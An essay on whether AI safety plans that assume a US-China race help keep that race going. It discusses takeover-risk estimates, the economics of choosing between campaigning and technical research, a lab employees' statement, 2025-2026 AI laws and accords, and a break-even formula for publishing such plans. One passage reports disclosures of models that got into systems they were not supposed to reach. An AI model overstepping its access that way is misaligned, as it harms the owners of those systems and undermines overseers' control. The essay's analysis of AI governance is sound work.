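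In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safeguards, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. That May, Senator Ted Cruz said in announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" that America should out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same month, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose to China without it, but it didn't become law.

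The companies made similar arguments when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that state laws could harm the economy and national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Even Anthropic, which generally supports regulation, asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

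These officials and companies argue that regulation would do harm by helping China, not that it is unnecessary or hopeless. Someone who believes this is trying to prevent regulation, so they don't need a safety researcher to say it is unlikely. The argument is also older than the safety plans. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

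None of the American officials, companies or trade groups that Abiri quotes cites a safety plan as a reason not to regulate. If critics are right that such plans give opponents of regulation an excuse, one would expect to find it in these quotations. Its absence isn't conclusive, because Abiri was collecting arguments about the race, not looking for mentions of safety plans, and a lobbyist could have cited one in a meeting or filing he doesn't discuss. But opponents of AI laws evidently have a popular argument, the race itself, that doesn't depend on safety plans.

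OpenAI came closest to suggesting that law was unnecessary. It proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between companies and the federal government, and complained about the burden of state laws. Similar offers reduced demand for regulation in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But OpenAI didn't base its proposal on a plan by outside safety researchers, and companies in other industries were making such offers long before anyone worried about AI takeover.

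Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Action Plan, made a more thoughtful version of the case in a September 2025 interview, after the plan's publication. He took seriously the possibility that superintelligence would arrive soon, but thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred layered technical defences and measures useful whatever happened, such as those that also make ordinary AI products more reliable. A race planner could agree with much of that list. But Ball held back on law because he was uncertain about the future, not because he assumed law would never come.

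Believing in a race doesn't always make people oppose regulation. In his farewell address, Joe Biden called for safeguards and insisted that America must lead China in AI. Abiri reports that Democrats in Congress tend to argue that well-designed rules would help America stay ahead. He finds that Beijing also treats AI as a contest between great powers. In 2023 it dropped a proposed licensing scheme for generative AI, but it still makes companies register their algorithms and pass security assessments.

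Abiri takes the competition for granted and argues for regulation anyway. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed soon loses the lead it gained. His article does cite one well-known piece of AI safety writing about a race, *AI 2027*, in a footnote supporting his warning that deregulation would remove the tools needed to keep very powerful AI under human control.

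## What researchers come to think is possible

American lobbyists don't seem to have relied on safety plans, but safety researchers read them and partly rely on them to decide what to work on. If researchers expect companies and governments to sacrifice very little for safety, it makes sense to choose projects that require little sacrifice. Fewer people then try to build political will, so it stays low, and newcomers to the field see good reason to expect it to remain low. A plan could entrench a race in this way even if no minister or chief executive ever heard of it.

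Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D is the clearest example. Under those plans a company spends a few months on safety or leaves the job to a small team. A researcher who follows the advice will design methods for such companies and won't spend much time persuading governments to agree to Plan A.

### Unlikely or immovable

This advice rests on the same *p* × *d* calculation. It favours Plans C and D partly because researchers would need to persuade company staff, many of whom they already know. Someone who spends the same years working on a treaty may achieve nothing.

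But this treats political will as fixed, and raising it could do more good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover risk is 60% if political will is low and 10% if it is high, and that there is a 10% chance of its being high. If a technical researcher's work would cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points when political will is low and do nothing otherwise, it would cut the risk by 0.018 points on average. A campaigner would match that by raising the chance of high political will by 0.036 points, or about 1 in 2,800.

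If everyone is more hopeful and puts the chance of high political will at 50%, the technical work is worth 0.010 points and the campaigner has to add 0.020. Lowering the chance from 50% to 10% less than doubles what a campaigner must achieve, so a low chance of political will is a fairly weak reason to give up on raising it. How far one extra person can shift that chance matters much more, and people easily confuse the two. A government with a 10% chance of acting could be persuaded by one good briefing, or it could be immovable.

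Pessimism probably sustains itself only if campaigning works better when more researchers do it. A call for a slowdown seems eccentric coming from one researcher but looks like a profession's opinion coming from several hundred. Suppose each campaigner adds 0.01 points to the chance of high political will when fewer than 50 others are campaigning, and 0.1 points when more are. In the original example, a campaigner then reduces risk by 0.005 points with few others campaigning and by 0.05 with many, compared with 0.018 for technical work. Researchers should therefore campaign if they expect many others to, and do technical work if they don't. This makes their choice an assurance game, in which either expectation comes true if they all share it.

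In technical work, by contrast, each extra person tends to add less, because the easiest improvements come first. As more people follow Greenblatt's advice, the next person has less reason to follow it, which should push some people back towards politics. The loop lasts only if having more colleagues raises the value of a campaigner's work by more than it lowers the value of a technical researcher's.

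Short timelines can distort these choices too. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, complained that people abandon promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that usually turns out to be worse. In reply, another forum user argued that forecasts had got governments to pay attention, and that a specific date can help people overcome a vague sense that everything is inevitable.

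One commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a forum discussion of the scenario, shared the planners' pessimism but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter agreed that there wasn't enough political will to restrict the spread of machine-learning advances, but still wanted most of the field's effort to go into preparing for the unlikely futures in which that suddenly changes. Card players call this "playing to your outs", which means that if only one card can save you, you play as though it's coming. This makes sense if the other futures are nearly hopeless. Greenblatt's estimates leave a one in four chance of avoiding takeover even under Plan E, so he has less reason to concentrate on the unlikely futures.

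### What colleagues privately want

If many staff at AI companies privately favoured restraint but thought that their colleagues didn't, the companies would have a problem that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The same thing happens in a lecture when all the students are lost but nobody asks a question, because each student takes the others' silence to mean that they have understood.

A small change in one person's willingness to speak can keep such a group quiet. Suppose 100 employees all want to slow down. One will say so regardless, another will speak up once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the second employee instead waits for two colleagues, only the first speaks and the other 99 stay silent, although they all still want to slow down as much as before.

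Some organisers of public statements have tried to fix this. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023, called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The organisers said people can find it difficult to voice their worries about the most severe risks. They wanted to make this easier, and to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, so that each would know that the others knew.

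Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, had a similar hope when he signed the employees' statement in July 2026. He wrote that once people in both countries and at all the companies see that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible". A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, so hardly anyone had to go first in public. Even so, 267 of the signers stayed anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

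Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count of how much of each company's staff had signed by that first evening, using LinkedIn for the size of the workforce:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

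Across the three companies, about 4% had signed. The other 96% may have disagreed, been nervous about signing, or not heard about it, since the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

The signers didn't all want the same thing either. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One Anthropic employee wrote beside his signature that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI employee was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

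A petition can't establish pluralistic ignorance, because it records what the signers want, not what they think their colleagues want. To test for it, someone would need to ask employees whether they would support a slowdown and what share of their colleagues they think would. If most say yes but guess that only a small minority of their colleagues would, they underestimate their colleagues' support.

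Correcting that mistake might not slow anybody down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI's leading figures that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, learning that everybody wants to slow down wouldn't be enough to make companies do it.

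### Saying it in public

In an online argument about how openly safety researchers should speak, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that researchers at AI companies should go well beyond "this is risky". If they believed it, they should say that they wished somebody would shut down every AI company, including their own, and that they did this work only because others were allowed to. He said several elected officials had reacted to the absence of such statements.

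Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that a handful of employees would sway politicians who had already heard the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. He would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 company employees were willing to give that warning. He thought internal memos and company discussion channels were a better way to change minds at work. A researcher who embarrasses the company on a podcast may lose permission to give interviews. Worse, senior managers may start to see safety staff in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them about more important decisions.

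Soares thought that even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. It would be enough for them to mention, in a friendly aside at the start or end of a technical interview, that the whole situation is crazy and stopping would be better. Otherwise listeners would hear two hours of cheerful talk about alignment methods and conclude that the scientists have things under control. Nanda partly accepted this. He said that anyone who thought he was fully speaking his mind on a recent podcast might have drawn some wrong conclusions, but he considered that an acceptable downside.

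A technical plan for a race can mislead newcomers in the same way as that podcast if its author privately wants a slowdown but doesn't mention it because they consider it someone else's subject.

Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. He thought that very few people in these settings act on their own beliefs, because nearly everyone is watching what everyone else is watching. At OpenAI he had felt vaguely afraid of speaking publicly, often without being able to name anything he should fear. Even when he hardly cared whether he left the company, he was scared of annoying people enough to lose his job.

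About 24 times as many people signed the employees' statement as Nanda had expected to make Soares's declaration. Nanda signed too, and said he was glad to see a consensus across the companies. His guess may still have been right, because the statement asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, so their staff risked little by signing. Soares called the text decent by the standards of 2024 but said it still played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought it went about as far as it could without losing signatures, and took the response as evidence of more support than he had expected. People had underestimated how many of their colleagues would back a mild statement, but it is still unclear how many would back a strong one.

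### The mistake before ChatGPT

Safety researchers have misjudged political will before. In a forum discussion after ChatGPT's release, a researcher then working at OpenAI wrote that the people most worried about AI had been far too pessimistic about governance until then. He said he and others had told them so at the time.

One of the pessimists largely agreed. From about 2018 to 2021 he had expected little from policy, mainly because he didn't know of any policies that seemed likely to help. He had also accepted an argument that AI developments would never shock many people out of business as usual, but they did. He blamed himself for trusting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, about how the world works even when Yudkowsky hadn't supported his claims with a clear model.

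His account also suggests how a planner's assumption can spread. He described a community in which many earnest young people want to help but can't tell which work is useful, so they follow a few respected figures. He had been one of them, and had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme that he couldn't evaluate. Many people in such a field may share an assumption that only a few have examined.

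The pessimism probably didn't prevent many laws. The OpenAI researcher himself thought the wave of interest in regulation couldn't have happened until ChatGPT came out. The pessimism more likely led to less preparation, because people who expect governments never to ask for advice have little reason to get any ready. He also thought policy specialists in Washington were too cautious after the mood changed. He wanted at least one person with solid credentials there to say publicly that they were seriously worried about an AI takeover.

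He conceded that outsiders undervalue policy specialists, who often can't talk about their successes. The former pessimist thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been warranted, since governments might still intervene in ways that made things much worse. But political will had risen from a low level within months, and anyone who had assumed it would stay low was badly placed to use the change.

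### Putting other options in front of people

*AI 2040* is partly an attempt to avoid repeating this mistake. The Astral Codex Ten post introducing it asks what it would take for us to honestly tell our children that we rose to the occasion, and suggests that being unable to think of an answer is itself a problem. *AI 2040* tries to provide an answer detailed enough for people to criticise.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo described to Lawfare a method he calls scenario scrutiny. You write out, year by year, what would happen if people carried out your plan, and often find that it would not work. He would like to see many competing scenarios, followed by war games in which somebody is assigned to break each plan. This should discipline optimists as well as people who expect to muddle through, since they too would have to describe how.

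In the scenario, the candidates in the 2028 presidential election debate five options. Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan C is to slow down a little while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or even military strikes. Plans A and S both involve a deal with China, Plan A for a cautious, transparent advance and Plan S for a complete shutdown. Kokotajlo pointed out that the list omits another option, which is for America to restrain itself first and hope that China follows.

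His bigger regret was that almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal, even in a scenario written to show that more was possible. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because Americans want it whatever China does and because it would make a deal more likely.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the broader criticism that Kokotajlo and his colleagues inadvertently reinforce a harmful story about a race with China. Kokotajlo replied that they talk about the race to reach policymakers, who already think in those terms. Ngo would rather challenge the premise by saying that nobody wins a race whose likely result is losing control of the AIs. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right about that". The charge of self-fulfilment usually concerns plans that accept the race, but Kokotajlo was granting that it might also apply to a plan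 for ending one.

Kokotajlo's odds have become more encouraging. While working on *AI 2040*, he gave Plan A a 15% chance and Plan D 30%. By early August he had changed these to 18% and 20%. His interviewer linked the change to the Hugging Face attack, but Kokotajlo wrote, in a note Mowshowitz quotes, that he was responding largely to the employees' statement, along with other evidence from the previous two months. He stressed that the odds were guesses and that his co-authors had different ones.

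Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained only three, so most of the lost probability must have gone elsewhere. Kokotajlo had become considerably less worried that companies would race flat out, but only slightly more hopeful about the deal he recommends. He told another interviewer that, overall, he didn't expect people to solve the problems in time. Still, he forecasts AI for a living and had underestimated how many insiders would publicly ask for a way to slow down. Researchers who pay less attention to politics could easily have underestimated the number by more.

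### Specialists and the balance of the field

None of this means that a particular researcher has to stop working on Plan D. Someone who is very good at catching misbehaving AI models may be a poor lobbyist, and the field would lose more than it gained by retraining that person. Technical work can also make political will more useful, because a government that gains an extra year needs to know what to do with it. Amodei's main objection to a pause in 2023 was that nobody would have known how to use the time.

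Many of the people who plan for low political will are also trying to raise it. Greenblatt co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and his Plan C roadmap with Larsen is a supplement to it. Nanda defended working quietly inside a company and later signed a public appeal. Their technical work doesn't seem to have persuaded any of them that a slowdown was hopeless.

Newcomers are more at risk of overlooking other futures, because they may read only the plan closest to their own skills. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues for plans that cover several possible futures, and praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that covers four. Barnett and Scher describe what would have to go right in each, and prefer the one they call "Off Switch and Halt", which seems to depend on the fewest conditions. A reader who starts with their report can still choose to specialise in the scenario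 of a careless company with ten worried employees, but will know which other futures need people working on them.

Funders and the organisers of training programmes mostly decide the balance between those futures. An individual researcher can reasonably take the level of political will as given, since one career seldom changes it. But a funder who pays for a hundred careers can't reasonably do the same, because what those people work on may help determine how much political will there is.

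## Whether the assumptions came true, and why

Nearly two years after Hobbhahn published his short-timeline plan, most of what he assumed has come true. The leading companies are still racing, Congress hasn't passed a major AI law, and no treaty limits AI development. Planners can take this as a sign that they forecast well, while critics can answer that people who expected such a world helped to keep it that way. Both sides predicted this outcome, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

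Even if the plans had some effect, they may deserve very little of the blame. In the earlier example, a plan raises the chance of a continued race from 70% to 72%. If somebody published it in a hundred worlds, the race would continue in 72 of them, but in 70 of those it would have continued anyway. So if the race does continue, the chance that the plan made the difference is 2 in 72, or about 3%. If the plan had raised the chance of a race from 10% to 20%, that figure would be 50%. The plan's share of the blame therefore depends heavily on how likely the race was without it.

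### Four tests

Nobody can rerun 2025 without the plans, but four questions help to separate an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one:

1. Timing: did the plan come before the change it supposedly caused?
2. Readership: did the people who changed course read it, or hear its assumptions from somebody who had?
3. Dose: did conduct change more where more people read it?
4. Sufficiency: would other causes have been enough?

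Timing is the easiest thing to check. If the change came before the plan, the plan didn't cause it. If the plan came first, that proves very little, since a weather forecast also comes before the rain without causing it.

Evidence of readership is stronger. Comparing places with many and few readers would be better still if readers were spread at random, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read plans about it and to work at companies that share their worries.

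The most important question is whether other causes were sufficient to produce a race, and answering it takes the most guesswork. Sufficiency can be a matter of degree. If other causes alone made a race 95% likely, a plan can have added at most five percentage points to that probability, however many people read it.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Hobbhahn's plan left room for compulsory audits, but not for major laws in the United States or Britain.

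California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), it also sets up a way to report serious safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

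New York's RAISE Act followed on 19 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Governor Hochul signed it a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. She signed the final version in March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the act covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires less of them than the text the legislature had passed.

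The federal government has acted without passing a law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with the White House. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

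The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their safety controls in place a month later. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

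| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for some unintended actions by their models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need a licence before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It has no binding federal safety standards |

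None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a big change from June, when a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also have overridden them.

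Britain seems to have passed nothing comparable to the American state laws. In November it signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Hobbhahn's assumption left out the European Union, which already had its AI Act. According to the National Law Review, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

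Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom among the governments, but not the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta didn't. Developers promised to have ways of shutting their models down, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks* (2026).

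### The scorecard

| What Hobbhahn assumed in January 2025 | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025, AIs can reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks that take people 2–4 hours | About 4–8 hours by the end of the year, at a 50% success rate | Roughly held |
| In 2026, they can reliably do 8-hour tasks and sometimes produce high-quality new research | 12–24 hours by July, at a 50% success rate; an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry | Held |
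| In 2027, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company | Not due yet | Open |
| Nobody is willing to stop racing | OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training, but no leading company has dropped out | Held |
| No major legislation in the United States | Two state laws on transparency; federal bills still pending | Held |
| No major legislation in Britain | Apparently none | Probably held |
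| No major changes in governance more generally | The White House asks to assess models before release and has negotiated voluntary audits | Held in part |
| No major international treaties | A voluntary declaration without the United States or China | Held |

The capability figures come from METR, which measures AI progress by how long its test tasks take human professionals. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the best models in July often completed tasks that take professionals 12 to 24 hours, and that this length had been doubling every four months. Working backwards from July at that rate gives the figure for the end of 2025. If the trend has continued, the best models can now complete tasks that take professionals well over 24 hours.

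Hobbhahn wrote "reliably", which is a higher standard than success half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that models always complete about a third of the tasks at that level, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. Wiblin adds that METR's human testers are new to each codebase, and that someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Even so, progress has been at least as fast as Hobbhahn's schedule, which many people thought extreme when he published it.

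Hobbhahn's milestone for 2027 looks less likely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Even the higher estimate makes his median date look early.

Whether companies have proved willing to slow down depends on how long a delay must be to qualify as slowing down. Hobbhahn's plan allowed for a wait of up to three months, so Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause don't count against him. They would if he had meant that nobody would ever hold back a training run.

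The general assumption about governance has held up worst. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies are already subject to a kind of federal approval that no statute requires and that few people expected from this president in January 2025.

Congress could still pass one of the three bills, perhaps after Democrats take control of it in January. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't apply for 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, when Hobbhahn expected AI companies to have at least ten thousand automated researchers. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately. Unless the Secretary used it, Hobbhahn's assumption could still hold in practice during the years he was worried about,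 even though Congress had passed a law.

### Investors and short timelines

AI progress has kept to Hobbhahn's schedule, but the timing is evidence against his plan having caused this. Progress on METR's measure had sped up by the middle of 2024, several months before he published. The companies evidently influenced Hobbhahn, rather than the reverse. He took his dates partly from company forecasts, and described his 2027 AIs as roughly the "geniuses in datacenters" from an essay that Amodei had published in October 2024. Anthropic repeated the forecast to the White House in March 2025, saying it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date.

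Money is more than enough to explain the speed. Wiblin estimates that the industry will spend about $600 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to reach a combined annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by December. Models that code well are particularly lucrative, and a company can also use them to build its next generation of models.

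This spending does depend on a belief that could fulfil itself. Wiblin calculates that the new data centres must bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, far more than AI was earning when he made the estimate. Investors are betting that AI will become useful enough to pay them back, and their money buys the chips that make it more useful. If everyone had expected slow progress, companies would have bought fewer chips and progress would probably have been slower. Short timelines may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, but mainly through the expectations of investors and chief executives, who have read far more about revenue than about safety.

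### Competition, the election and China

The companies were already racing when Hobbhahn wrote that nobody would stop, so his plan can't have started the race either. It could still have helped keep the race going by making safety staff resigned to it.

Researchers and at least one funder's staff seem to have known about the plan, and they are the readers critics have most reason to worry about. LessWrong's page for *What's the short timeline plan?* lists two dozen posts and comments that link to it, the latest from March 2026. One describes the technical safety research that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to pay for, and another announces a contest for better AGI safety plans. The forum tracks only links from LessWrong and a sister site, so the list would not show whether the plan was cited in a company's internal memo or a legislator's office.

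If such writing made companies more resigned to racing, the effect should be largest at Anthropic, whose staff probably read the most of it. The evidence there is mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it also delayed training later in the year, and its employees were about five times as likely as Google's to sign the call for ways to slow down. Even consistent evidence would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI.

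Commercial competition alone would have kept the race going. The leading companies compete for the same customers, investors and staff, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the promise. Meta and xAI have raced just as hard, though neither is known for studying safety plans.

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safeguards less than three weeks after Hobbhahn's post appeared, but the timing is little evidence that the post caused the revocation. The Republican Party had already promised it in its July 2024 platform, and the November election let Trump keep that promise. The election also explains much of what followed, including the administration's effort to stop states from regulating AI, but not all of it, since Congress hadn't passed a major AI law under Biden either.

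The state laws also turned out modest for reasons unrelated to safety plans. Newsom vetoed the stronger California bill before Hobbhahn wrote anything about short timelines, and then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis for the weaker bill. Andrews attributes the changes to New York's bill to pressure from the technology industry.

Rivalry between the United States and China was enough to prevent a treaty long before 2025. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a more plausible influence than Hobbhahn's plan, given its timing and readership, but it recommended a race. If it helped to rule out a treaty, that is weak evidence about the influence of people who plan for a race without recommending it.

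None of the assumptions that came true passes all four tests, and most fail the first. I think Hobbhahn mostly described conditions that other people had created. The tests could miss a small effect, especially on what safety staff asked for, but probably not a large one.

### Bad news that led to action

Expecting Washington to do nothing seems to have encouraged some state officials to act. Newsom's office said SB 53 was particularly important because the federal government had failed to pass sensible AI policy, and that the new law "fills this gap". Andrews quotes a similar complaint from New York that the federal government "lags behind". Like Palacio-Vera's hermits, these officials had a reason to act because they believed nobody else would. The assumption was right about Congress, but it also helped produce laws in two states.

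Frightening warnings also contributed. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) refer to catastrophic risk and cite the governor's expert report and testimony from hearings. A bill analysis from the California Legislature names three groups as the source of the bill, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign for AI safety rules. The people who pushed for the law took the warnings seriously and did not give up on politics.

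This claim needs the same tests as the critics' claim. The warnings came before the laws, and the lawmakers clearly heard them. California probably has more readers of AI safety writing than any other state, and it was the first to legislate. If such writing made people give up on law, we would expect the opposite. But California also has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to Newsom's office, so it had more reason than most states to regulate AI whatever its residents read.

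In Washington, actual incidents seem to have influenced policy more than warnings about future ones. The White House accord asks companies to keep their models from hacking into other systems, and Mascellino connects this to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that had got into systems they weren't supposed to reach. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration's new AI task force told companies to report such incidents when it began work in October.

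There is no comparable evidence for bleak scenarios. *AI 2027* had an ideal reader in Vice-President Vance. But when the White House announced the accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The SAFE AI Act may be the best sign so far that safety writing can move legislators towards restraint. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with "pacing", the word used in the company employees' statement in July. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how quickly capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For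 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The timing and vocabulary are consistent with the statement having influenced the bill, though the summer's incidents could have prompted a similar bill without it. The statement also differs from a plan that takes the race for granted, because the employees asked for a way to slow down.

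## When a plan for a bad world is worth publishing

Hobbhahn's plan probably did little to keep the race going, but it may also have done little good, so publishing it was not necessarily worthwhile. Anyone considering publishing a plan for race conditions has to weigh making the race slightly safer against making it slightly more likely, which takes a short calculation.

### The break-even condition

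Let *p* be the chance of race conditions if nobody publishes the plan. Let *R*(race) be the takeover risk under those conditions, and *R*(restraint) the risk if companies and governments hold back. The overall risk is

*p* × *R*(race) + (1 − *p*) × *R*(restraint).

Publishing the plan changes two of these numbers. Companies in a race handle their AIs a little better, which cuts *R*(race) by δ. Some readers also give up on preventing the race, which raises *p* by ε. The overall risk becomes

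(*p* + ε) × (*R*(race) − δ) + (1 − *p* − ε) × *R*(restraint).

Subtracting the old risk from the new one gives the change:

ε × (*R*(race) − *R*(restraint) − δ) − *p* × δ.

The benefit, *p* × δ, is the planners' usual case for their work. The rest is the harm from turning some restrained worlds into racing ones. The plan does net harm when

ε > *p*δ / (*R*(race) − *R*(restraint) − δ).

Suppose that the chance of a race is 50%, and that takeover risk is 75% in a race and 7% in a restrained world, the two ends of Greenblatt's scale. If the plan cuts the risk in a race by five percentage points, to 70%, it lowers overall risk by 2.5 points. But each percentage point it adds to the chance of a race raises overall risk by 0.63 points, so the plan breaks even if it makes a race about four points more likely. It would have to turn about one in twelve restrained worlds into a racing one to do that.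 Both this and the five-point cut would be large effects for a forum post.

### Which inputs matter most

Hamamoto reproduces Eli Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040*, which are another source for the two risks besides Greenblatt's scale. Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding takeover in a race at nearly full speed, 40% if the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and 72% under the verified international slowdown. The corresponding risks of takeover are 75%, 60% and 28%. He isn't at all confident in the exact figures, only that the slowdown is substantially better than the alternatives that keep development going.

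| Chance of a race | Cut in risk during a race | Risk in a race, and otherwise | Rise in the chance of a race at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 75%, 7% | 4.0 points |
| 25% | 5 points | 75%, 7% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 75%, 7% | 7.1 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 75%, 7% | 8.6 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 75%, 7% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 0.1 points | 75%, 7% | 0.07 points |
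| 50% | 5 points | 75%, 28% | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 75%, 60% | 25 points |

The last two rows differ only in what would have happened instead of the race. If a gloomy plan prevents a treaty, a rise of six points is enough to cancel the plan's benefit. If it only prevents a leading company from waiting a few months, the rise has to be 25 points. Critics therefore need to say which better outcome they think the plans prevent, and the less ambitious that outcome is, the weaker their case.

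The chance of a race matters less than the planners' arguments suggest, but a very high chance can be decisive because a plan can't raise it above 100%. With the risks from the first row, a plan that cuts risk by five points can't do net harm if the chance of a race is already above about 93%. This is the precise version of the defence that the race will happen anyway, and it requires a lot of confidence that a race is coming. The five *AI 2040* authors who gave odds put a nearly full-speed race at no more than 50%. According to Hamamoto, they gave another 10% to 20% to a leader that spends some of its lead, so the two together come to at most 70%.

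Of all the inputs, people know least about the cut in risk. The break-even point is almost proportional to it, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of a hundred. Shlegeris and one of his commenters disagreed by a factor of ten just about how much computing power the ten worried employees would get. So the argument over whether to publish is largely about whether the safety measures work.

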